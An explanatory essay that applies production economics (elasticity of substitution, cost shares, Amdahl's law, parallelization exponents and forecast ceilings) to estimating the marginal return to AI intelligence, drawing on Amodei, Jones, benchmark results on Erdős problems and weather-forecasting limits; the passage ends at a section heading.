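# Treating intelligence as a factor of production: how to estimate its marginal return

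## The question and the economics it needs

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra output from a little more thinking when everything else stays the same. Economists have long used this idea for labor, land and capital, which they call factors of production. For example, how much a farm gains from one more worker depends on how much land it has. The idea is now useful for intelligence too, because AI can add to the world's supply of intelligence, and nobody is sure how much science or the wider economy would gain.

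Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the question its current form in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay considers what "powerful AI" could do for health, poverty and government in the five to ten years after it arrives. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He illustrates the limits on what such a system could do with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. He proposes asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?", and then looking for whatever runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

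Amodei rejects two opposite views. The first is that superior intelligence builds on itself and solves nearly every scientific and practical problem within days. He answers that people still have to build the hardware and run the experiments. The second is that data and social change already limit progress, so minds better than ours would add very little. He says that the economics writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would help solve faster, provided they could also direct work in the physical world. These replies rule out little beyond the extremes. Most tasks lie somewhere in between, and we have to estimate where.

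### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells in a dish take time to grow, and when each experiment depends on the result of the last, a project has a minimum length that more thinking can't shorten. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence in their place would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

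Intrinsic complexity is another limit. Three bodies that pull on one another by gravity move chaotically, so a small error in measuring where they start grows exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring twice as precisely extends the forecast by one day, and measuring a thousand times as precisely extends it by about ten. Humans also impose constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, which a well-behaved AI would respect even where they slow it down. Finally, physical laws impose constraints of their own. For instance, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation.

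Amodei introduces the list as factors that "limit or are complementary to intelligence", but limits and complements are different. Data and laboratory time are complements, because a laboratory can buy more of them and its thinkers become more useful when it does. Chaos and physical law are limits, since nothing a laboratory could buy would make a chaotic system predictable far ahead. Human constraints are a mixture, because a company can pay for more trial sites but cannot legitimately buy a change in the law. Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in the long run, so the list describes the short run best.

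Even people who accept the list disagree about how much each item matters. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Cowen replied that he sees human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as more binding than Amodei does, and so expects slower progress. He gave no numbers. Amodei thinks that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, but he bases this figure on the history of past discoveries and his own experience as a biologist. Someone with different experience could reasonably choose another. The economics of production offers a way to estimate the figure from quantities that other people can check.

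### Planes, pilots and sorties

A production function gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are planes and pilots, and the output is sorties (single flights) per day. The marginal return to pilots, which textbooks call the marginal product, is the number of extra sorties that one more pilot makes possible. Macmillan's *Production in the Short Run*, a chapter of a microeconomics textbook, defines it with the other input held constant. So the table below keeps the air force at ten planes, varies the number of pilots, and gives the sorties under three invented production functions. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other.

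| Pilots, with 10 planes | Each plane flies once a day and needs its own pilot (σ = 0) | Fresh crews let planes fly more often, up to twice a day (σ = 0.5) | Pilots can do the work of planes (σ infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 18 | 50 |
| 190 | 10 | 19 | 100 |

The column for σ = 0.5 follows a simple formula:

sorties = 2 × planes × pilots ÷ (planes + pilots)

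Between 10 and 15 pilots, each new pilot adds 0.4 of a sortie. Between 15 and 30 each adds 0.2, between 30 and 90 only 0.05, and after that 0.01. Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal returns. People often take "diminishing" to mean "negative" or "small", but total output never falls here, and diminishing returns can still add up to large gains. If sorties rose with the square root of the number of pilots, returns would diminish at every step, yet a hundred times as many pilots would fly ten times as many sorties, with no upper limit. With σ = 0.5, ten planes can never fly more than 20 sorties, however many pilots there are. Knowing that returns diminish therefore doesn't tell us whether output has a limit.

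Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other worth more, as planes do for pilots. They are substitutes when one can take the other's place. Most pairs are a bit of both, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one replaces the other. It is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. At σ = 0.5, if pilots become 10% cheaper relative to planes, the air force raises the number of pilots per plane by about 5%. If one input becomes unlimited while the other stays fixed, output stays finite when σ is below 1, as in the first two columns of sorties, and grows without bound when σ is 1 or above.

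Amodei's two extremes correspond roughly to the outer columns of the table. The first, instant transformation, assumes that intelligence can substitute for everything else, so that more thinking makes up for a lack of laboratories or time. The second, almost no effect, assumes that the world already has about as much intelligence as its other inputs can use.

The remaining term is cost share, the fraction of all spending that goes to one input. Suppose the air force pays for pilots and planes according to what the last pilot and the last plane add. With 10 pilots and σ = 0.5, half of its spending goes to pilots. With 30 pilots the share is a quarter, and with 90 it is a tenth. The share falls because σ is below 1, so pay per pilot, relative to the price of a plane, falls by a larger factor than the number of pilots rises. The share also measures the marginal return directly, since 1% more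 pilots adds 0.5% more sorties when there are 10 pilots and 0.1% more when there are 90.

This makes the idea usable outside an invented air force, because accountants record spending but nobody records marginal returns. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) took up Amodei's question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* and proved the same relation for research. If machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. American and OECD statistics put labor's share of that spending at about two thirds, so if machines accounted for all the rest, making them 1% better would speed up research by about a third of a percent. Jones warns that this estimate is generous, because much of the non-labor third goes to buildings and materials, which AI cannot readily replace. The rule also holds only for small changes,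 since the machines' share of spending shrinks as they improve.

### Four meanings of diminishing returns

People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may be making any of four claims.

They may mean that the other inputs run short, which is the air force's problem. Amodei uses the phrase this way in a footnote predicting that AI will keep getting smarter quickly while factors other than intelligence come to limit its effects. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) build a model of economic growth on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, output depends on many tasks with σ below 1, so every task is essential. If a society could perform all its tasks but one in infinite amounts, its total output would equal its output of the remaining task. They call such tasks weak links. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, from the Brookings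 Institution, applies the same reasoning to two broad sectors, one physical and one made up of intelligence. The two are complements, so the marginal return to intelligence saturates.

A different claim is that the task itself has a ceiling, a best performance that no mind could exceed with the information available. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, since at some point the ball is very nearly a sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because chance decides so much of the result. Noah Smith quotes both views on his economics blog Noahpinion. He allows that they may be right but still expects large gains, because a ceiling on how well one mind can do a task does not limit how many minds can work at once. He imagines a refinery that records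 everything its workers do and has AI comb the recordings for small improvements, which would not require a mind cleverer than a good engineer.

The third claim is that each further gain in intelligence costs more to make than the last. This concerns the price of intelligence, not its return, but the two are easy to confuse when the subject is AI that helps to build better AI. A forum post titled *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* argues from intuition that returns on investment in cognitive ability will fall steeply just beyond the human level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a condition for when growth would slow. If doubling research effort yields less than one doubling of progress, each round of progress supports less research than the next round requires, and growth slows. If it yields more than one doubling, progress speeds up. By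 this test, returns can diminish considerably before growth slows.

The extra output may also be worth less. Once a program has filled in a household's tax return perfectly, the household doesn't need a second one. Benjamin Jones's model measures progress in whatever units suit the field, such as years of healthy life or working software, and he notes that calculating a rate of return requires putting a value on those units. Across a whole economy, the shortage of other inputs appears again, but the inputs are industries rather than planes and pilots. Jones argues that overall productivity depends more on the fields that advance slowly than on those that advance quickly, so abundant cheap software is worth less when housing or nursing has not kept up.

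The claim that making language models smarter brings diminishing returns can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Developers train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and they track its average error. According to *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), that error becomes exponentially harder to reduce as the model grows, so the claim is true if it means that each further gain takes more resources than the last. The paper also assumes that economic value rises faster than the scale of the inputs, because models suddenly become more useful when they pass thresholds such as learning to reason or to write code. It sets the exponent at 1.3, so doubling all the inputs yields about two and a half times the value. If that is right, the claim is false when it means that the extra output is worth less.

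The 1.3 is calibrated to the present stage of the technology and could drop once models have passed the most valuable thresholds. It also assumes that all the inputs grow together. The paper treats those inputs as complements, with σ at about 0.83, so a developer who increases only one of them still runs short of the others. The claim is therefore true here if it means that other inputs run short, but false if it means that extra output loses its value.

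Asking what would fix the problem can show which claim somebody is making. If other inputs are scarce, the fix is more of them, such as more planes or laboratory time. If intelligence is expensive to make, cheaper computing or a better training method helps. If the output has lost its value, new uses for it help. If the task has a true ceiling, only new information that changes the task helps.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

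*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects predictions of how much AI will add to economic growth, which range from a small fraction of a percentage point a year to well over ten points. Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add about 0.07 points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labor and capital do not explain. The OECD estimates a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI. Anton Korinek models an economy in which machines outperform most workers at their jobs and productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. These figures describe different futures, since Acemoglu counts only the near-term adoption he considers realistic, while Korinek assumes a far more capable technology.

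Differences in assumed capability explain only part of the spread, though. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters to predict growth under fixed scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists who took that scenario as given expected growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% interval for 2050 of 1.0% to 7.0%. Karger and colleagues found that their experts' disagreement about the long run came more from beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy than from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. They note that others hold the opposite view.

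Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to economists taking weak links seriously as a limit on growth. The survey is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The economists who wrote out their reasons mentioned human labor as a bottleneck and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, but also aging populations, trade wars and slow adoption. Some of the gap is about the return to intelligence and some is about politics and demography, so an estimate of that return can narrow only the first part.

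The estimate first needs a unit. Pilots are easy to count, but more intelligence could mean more copies of a mind, a faster mind or a better one, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes all three. The next step is to estimate the ceiling, which is how much better anyone could do the task with the available information. The cost share and σ then give the limit that the other inputs set. The estimator has to decide whether AI counts as labor, capital or technology to know whose cost share to use, and has to estimate σ from evidence, since small changes in it move the limit a great deal. The estimate then needs two corrections, one for the time it takes to replace inputs that are fixed today and one for cases where clever reasoning can replace new data. The method can then be tested on the known histories of mathematics, biology and physics before it is applied to AI research, where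 the output is itself more intelligence, and finally to the growth of the whole economy.

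## Choosing a unit: copies, speed or quality

The usual candidates for a unit of intelligence are speed, copies and quality. They come from three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a great many lesser minds that together outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

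Most descriptions of advanced AI combine copies, speed and quality, as Amodei's definition of powerful AI does. Estimating the marginal return requires separating them, because each contributes to output by a different formula and has different limits.

### Copies

The usual formula for copies is a power law:

output = N^λ

If one copy working on a problem produces an output of 1, N copies produce N^λ, where the parallelization exponent λ measures how well the work divides. At λ = 1, a hundred copies do a hundred times as much as one. At λ = 0.5 they do ten times as much, and at λ = 0 the other 99 add nothing. Adding 1% more copies raises output by about λ percent, so the exponent also gives the marginal return.

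Small differences in λ have a large effect on output when N is large. The Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarizes an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind on how many agents (AI programs that plan and act over many steps) future computing could run. On his more cautious estimate, the number could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within a decade. A billion times as many copies produce about 32,000 times as much if λ is 0.5, but only about 180 times as much if it is 0.25.

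We can estimate λ roughly from repeated attempts at the same problems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level mathematics problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so the two runs together solved eight. λ would be 0 if the second run had solved only the same six problems, and 1 if it had solved six new ones, for a total of twelve. A total of eight gives a λ of about 0.4. This mainly illustrates the method, because it rests on one pair of runs with slightly different set-ups.

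Those two runs did not need to communicate, but copies that share a job do. The computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Eight people form 28 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that build web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the team grew to about eight, and more after that. Token use does not measure output, so the most productive team may be a different size.

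In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of single agents and teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The six tests included web browsing, financial analysis, software repair and planning in a game, and every combination had the same tools, instructions and total computing. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator beat a single agent by 80.8%. On planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a coordinator that checked the work held this to 4.4. When a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower the score.

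Kim and colleagues held total computing fixed, so their teams did no more thinking than the single agent and only divided it among more agents. The experiment therefore measures the effect of dividing work, whereas somebody who buys more copies usually buys more computing as well. Their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in scores, so the 45% threshold is only a tendency. The model did correctly predict the best team structure in 87% of held-out cases, which is good evidence that λ depends on the task and how the work is organized, and that there is no single λ for AI. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests measuring the marginal return to copies more directly, by comparing two designs that differ by one agent and counting that agent's cost.

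The exponent may also change as AI improves. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, treat coordination as an ability that AI can gain separately from skill at particular tasks. In his summary, Imas calls the solo agent "the wrong economic object", because firms compete as organizations. He refers to economist Ronald Coase's argument that a firm stops growing when organizing one more activity internally costs more than buying it on the market. Agents that cooperate well enough could remove that limit. The essay works out what would follow if AI reached that level of cooperation, but leaves open whether and when it will.

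Some researchers at Google expect the largest gains to come from many agents working together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong", and Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect societies of agents to have abilities that no single model has. Both essays draw an analogy with evolution, in which cells formed bodies and animals formed societies. The analogy makes a high λ possible for AI, but the planning results show that a group can also do worse than one of its members.

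### Speed

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made the equivalent point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time and becomes k times faster, then

speedup of the whole project = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

If two years of a ten-year project go to thinking and eight go to growing cells, building equipment and waiting for results, then f, the share of time spent thinking, is 0.2.

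| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time for everything else | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 10 times human | 10 weeks | 8 years | 8.2 years |
| 100 times human | 1 week | 8 years | 8.02 years |
| Infinitely fast | none | 8 years | 8 years |

Infinitely fast thought would shorten the project by a fifth. The two ends of Amodei's range, 10 and 100 times human speed, change the project's length by amounts that differ by only about two months. The value of f matters far more. If thinking took eight of the ten years, infinitely fast thought would cut the project to two.

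This is the air force's problem with time in place of money. If thinking runs at speed k and everything else at speed m, the project takes 2/k + 8/m years, and the number of projects finished per year behaves like the sorties with σ = 0.5. Thinking's 20% share of the time replaces the pilots' share of cost, so making thinking 1% faster shortens the project by about 0.2%.

Counting hours of effort easily gives the wrong f, because scientists do much of their thinking while an experiment runs, and speeding up that thinking saves no time. Only thinking that the rest of the project is waiting for counts toward f. The formula also assumes a fixed project plan, but a faster thinker might use the extra thought to design a project that needs fewer experiments.

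A fast mind can work on other projects during the eight years. At a hundred times human speed, it can think through a hundred such projects in the time a person needs for one, provided that a hundred laboratories are available. Each project still takes eight years, so speed has a small return in how soon a given result arrives and a potentially large one in how many results arrive.

Amdahl's law applies to copies as well, since some thinking has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of the thinking can't be divided, no number of copies can do it more than ten times as fast as one copy. A power law with λ = 0.5 has no such limit and passes a tenfold speedup after a hundred copies. The two formulas can give similar results over the range where there is data and diverge beyond it, which is a good reason to distrust a λ measured on teams of ten when the question concerns a billion copies.

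### Quality

A higher-quality mind can do tasks that no number of copies of a lesser mind could do. Bostrom, for example, doubted that an office building full of hack writers could write a novel as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

Usually, though, the lesser mind has some small chance on each attempt, and then copies can make up for quality. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

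1 − (1 − p)^N

The table gives the number of attempts a weaker mind needs to match a better mind that solves a certain problem half the time.

| Weaker mind's chance per attempt | Attempts needed to match the better mind |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

The exchange rate between quality and copies depends on how hard the problem is for the weaker mind and how easily the results can be checked. Sixty-nine attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing 69 proposed cancer drugs is expensive.

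### The Erdős problems

Mathematics is therefore a convenient field for comparing quality with quantity. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom, who runs a catalog of these problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help.

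A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so Astra solved its two with roughly half as much text for the same money.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered its usage at Sol's, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, they counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a disproof that cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a display that overstated how much money it had left.

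Two successes against none in 68 tries could easily be chance. The repeated runs are more convincing, because Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, while each of the other models had failed at both. This is good evidence of a difference in quality at that budget, but it doesn't show that the older models would fail however many tries they had, because each had only one try at each problem and nobody spent more on them.

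Adamczewski and Bloom later made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different set-ups. These raised its total from two solved problems to five, at a cost of over $220,000 compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Spending eleven times as much thus produced two and a half times as many solutions, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This is close to the figure from GPT-5 Pro's two runs, but the agreement means little because the extra money paid for longer attempts as well as more of them, and some of it went on problems that Astra had already solved.

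Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. If its average chance of success had been 1.7% per attempt, 172 straight failures would have happened only about one time in twenty. Its true chance is probably lower, and it could be zero for some problems and modest for others. Adamczewski and Bloom ask for a systematic study of how solutions increase with more attempts and with a larger budget per attempt, which would separate the effect of more copies from that of longer thinking.

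Because the proofs must be formal, the scores may understate how well the models reason. A model could find the right argument but run out of money while formalizing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The remaining problems were also more solvable than Astra's failures might suggest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. To estimate how much of this came from a better model and how much from more attempts, we would need the number of attempts and the spending behind each proof, including failed attempts.

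### When the three add up to one number

It would be convenient to combine copies, speed and quality into a single quantity of intelligence and then ask for its marginal return. The economist Wassily Leontief worked out in 1947 when this kind of step is legitimate. Suppose output depends on copies (C), speed (S), quality (Q) and laboratories (L):

output = F(C, S, Q, L)

We want a single index of intelligence, I, such that

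output = G(I(C, S, Q), L)

Leontief showed that inputs can be combined into a single index only if the rate of exchange between any two of them doesn't depend on the input outside the index. For an index that includes copies and speed, for example, the extra speed needed to make up for losing one copy must be the same whether the world has one laboratory or a thousand.

The condition fails in a simple example. If a hundred copies share one laboratory and all work on its one project, then at λ = 0.5 they do ten times the thinking of one mind, so a single mind at ten times the speed could replace them. If they instead have a hundred laboratories with separate projects, each copy takes one project, and a single mind would need a hundred times the speed to keep up. The speed needed to match a hundred copies therefore depends on the number of laboratories.

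Quality fails the condition because the number of weaker attempts that can replace one better attempt depends on how hard the answers are to check. If a computer can check every answer at almost no cost, 69 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each are as good as one attempt with a 50% chance, but they are much worse if each check takes a year in a clinic.

The condition holds in some useful cases. Within one project whose λ is fixed, N^λ × k is a proper index of thinking, so a hundred copies at ten times human speed count as 100 when λ is 0.5. For many separate tasks that need no coordination, copies times speed gives the number of human-equivalent workers. People use this calculation when they turn a million copies at a hundred times human speed into a hundred million researchers. It is reasonable for translating documents but works poorly for a single chain of experiments.

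Economists have already had this argument about capital. In 1953 Joan Robinson asked what unit could measure a collection of machine tools, trucks and buildings. Adding up their prices is circular, because the price of a machine depends on the interest rate, which the theory was supposed to explain using the quantity of capital. Paul Samuelson, who had defended the measure, conceded in 1966 that a fall in the interest rate can make firms return to a method they had abandoned at a higher rate, so a lower rate doesn't reliably lead firms to use "more capital". In 1969 Franklin Fisher found that one production function can describe all the firms in an economy together only under conditions so strict that real economies almost certainly violate them.

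Economists kept measuring capital anyway, mostly because the totals fitted the data. Fisher tested that defense in 1971 by simulating economies that violated his conditions for aggregation. An aggregate production function still predicted wages well whenever labor's share of income stayed roughly constant, so a good fit doesn't prove that the aggregate exists.

Intelligence can be measured by spending on computing, much as capital was measured by its money value. A dollar can buy another attempt, a longer attempt or a better model, and adding up dollars treats the three as interchangeable at today's prices. The $220,000 spent on the Erdős problems is such a total. It measures cost accurately, but if the price of the better model changed, the same sum would buy a different amount of mathematics.

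### How many dimensions quality has

Quality may itself be more than one quantity. The economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026 whether an AI that becomes superintelligent in a few areas can then easily learn nearly everything else. Smarter people may have a few better general abilities that help them learn about everything faster, or they may have better brain hardware that lets them apply the same large library of particular methods faster and more reliably. If the second explanation is right, developers would have to build up AI's abilities separately in a great many fields.

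Hanson gives the example of a country that trains its students only in mathematics. Employers there could do quite well by giving the best students the most important jobs, since people who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well. But the country would not get rich by selling mathematical advice to the world, because there is little demand for it. Skill in mathematics is thus a good sign of a person's ability but not much of a substitute for other skills.

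He bets on hardware and many particular methods. He expects that even a runaway improvement in AI's mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy, because such an AI couldn't learn most other jobs much faster. He points out that AI has gained most in fields where results are easy to verify, and that total pay to software engineers hasn't noticeably risen. A reader replied that it's too early to conclude much from the pay figures, because most firms haven't yet gone through a single annual review or hiring plan since coding agents became clearly useful.

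Test scores offer a little evidence both for and against ranking models by a single general ability. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports indexes that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so no single ranking is correct for every field. Yet each model is near the top on both indexes, as we would expect if a general ability accounted for much of the difference between good and bad models. Both indexes cover work where answers are easy to check, so the scores aren't evidence about nursing or law.

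The dispute over how many dimensions intelligence has matters because it determines how widely an estimate applies. If there are only a few, a return to quality measured on Erdős problems would be some evidence about the return in drug design, but if there are many, each field needs its own measurement. Some of the researchers who expect progress to come from societies of agents think there are many. Velikov's *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, a summary of the essay by Evans and colleagues, describes their view of intelligence as "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity".

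### Borrowing a return from the wrong unit

The most common mistake is to estimate the return to one unit and apply it to another. For example, someone might calculate that infinitely fast thought would shorten a ten-year project by a fifth and conclude that AI can speed up science by only a quarter, but this ignores the gains from running more projects or having better ideas. Someone might also use a λ estimated from the number of human researchers to predict the effect of a smarter model, but that λ describes the effect of adding more minds of the same kind.

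Amodei's case for a tenfold rise in the rate of major biological discoveries uses evidence about both quality and copies. He observes that a tiny number of researchers make most such discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and infers that skill matters more than luck. That is evidence about quality, though successful scientists also get more money and better equipment, which would produce the same pattern. He also argues that most of the discoveries are independent of one another, so people can pursue many at once, which is evidence about copies. His prediction concerns "a lot more talented, creative researchers", which could mean better researchers or more of them. If it means more people as good as today's best, a tenfold gain would require a hundred times as many if λ = 0.5 and ten times as many if λ = 1.

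Amodei has been clearer elsewhere about which unit he trusts. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him telling the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubts whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. In other words, he doubts that quality beyond genius adds much to those tasks once there are enough copies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that he seems to assume a million AIs slightly smarter than the best humans and perhaps a hundred times faster, when nothing stops AI from becoming radically smarter, faster and more numerous. The commenter is right that the essay gives no reason for ability to stop near the top of the human range. Whether further gains in ability would matter depends on how much room each task leaves to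 do better than a genius.

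## Finding how much better a task can be done

How much better a task can be done depends on its ceiling, the best performance any mind could reach with the information available. A task can have a ceiling even when every other input is plentiful. For example, nobody can expect to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, however many thinkers work on it. Someone who filmed the coin as it was tossed might do better, but the new information makes it a different task.

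Forecasting makes the idea exact. Forecasters often score a prediction by its squared error. They take the difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and square it. If the available information supports a chance p and the forecaster says q, then

average squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains even for a forecaster who forecasts exactly p. The second is the forecaster's mistake, the only part that better thinking can reduce. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a bill will pass, and a good analyst says 40%. The analyst's average squared error is 0.22 and a perfect forecaster's is 0.21, so perfect thinking would remove less than 5% of the analyst's error.

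A small gain in accuracy can still be worth a lot. If a prediction market puts a bill's chance of passing at 40%, a trader who knows that it is 30% can pay 60 cents for a bet against the bill that is worth 70 cents on average, a return of 17%. We therefore can't work out the ceiling on value from the ceiling on accuracy alone.

### The case that people are already close to the ceiling

In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimality bound. Smith interprets this as the ability to extract information from data, and nobody can extract more than the data contain. Chollet accepts that clever people have not quite reached the bound and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools, so the fair comparison is between a machine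 and people with computers.

Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single scale like height but calls the rest of his argument mostly wrong. The weak point is the step from "there is a bound" to "we are near it". Two engines can have the same bound of 100% efficiency, but one that turns 90% of its fuel into motion can improve by only a ninth, while one that turns 20% into motion can improve fivefold. Chollet asserts in his posts that human intelligence is near its bound but offers no measurement.

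Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections is easier to test. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI can far surpass people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks, and that in many others the irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

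The investor Clifford Sosin (2026), whom Smith also quotes, argues that missing facts about the world set the limit. He pictures our knowledge as thinly scattered facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. Reasoning does extremely well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, because answers there vary smoothly between the known facts and people can check them. But most of what matters, he argues, is the behavior of complex systems, where even a smarter reasoner lacks facts that it can't produce by thinking.

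Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, so the problems that remain are those where it is worth less. If he is right, gains in mathematics and coding overstate what the same intelligence would achieve elsewhere. Yet he includes weather forecasting among the fields that AI has changed. Weather is a standard example of a system with a hard limit on prediction, so even a task with a low ceiling can have room for improvement.

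### How chaos sets a ceiling

Weather is chaotic in the same way as Amodei's three bodies, and a formula shows how far better measurement extends a forecast. If e is the error in the starting measurement, then

error after time t = e × exp(t ÷ τ)

where τ is the error-growth time, in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. A forecast is useful until its error reaches some size E that the user can't tolerate, so

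forecast horizon = τ × ln(E ÷ e)

| Starting error, as a fraction of E | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 6.9 τ |
| One millionth | 13.8 τ |
| One billionth | 20.7 τ |

Each thousandfold cut in the starting error extends the prediction by 6.9 error-growth times (τ). If the error doubles every day, τ is about 1.44 days, which gives the ten days in the three-body example. Averaging independent measurements reduces the error only in proportion to the square root of their number, so each thousandfold cut takes a million times as many measurements.

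A smarter forecaster can gain a lot while the model of the system is poor. Once the model is good, the remaining gain comes from estimating the starting state more accurately. How far ahead the forecaster can predict grows only with the logarithm of that accuracy, so even a large improvement extends the forecast modestly.

The formula puts no limit on the forecast horizon, which keeps growing slowly as the error shrinks. Real weather may have a limit, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969. If removing the errors at one scale added ten days, the next smaller scale five, and the one after that two and a half, the total would never reach twenty. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives about 15 days as the point at which weather forecasts become random.

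Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Mukunda compares two attempts at powered flight in 1903. Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', designed an inherently stable plane, which plunged into the Potomac River. The Wrights accepted an unstable plane that the pilot would constantly correct, as a cyclist does. Frequent corrections stop small errors from growing, so the pilot doesn't have to predict far ahead. Anyone estimating a ceiling on performance should therefore check whether the goal requires predicting far ahead.

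### Smith's reply

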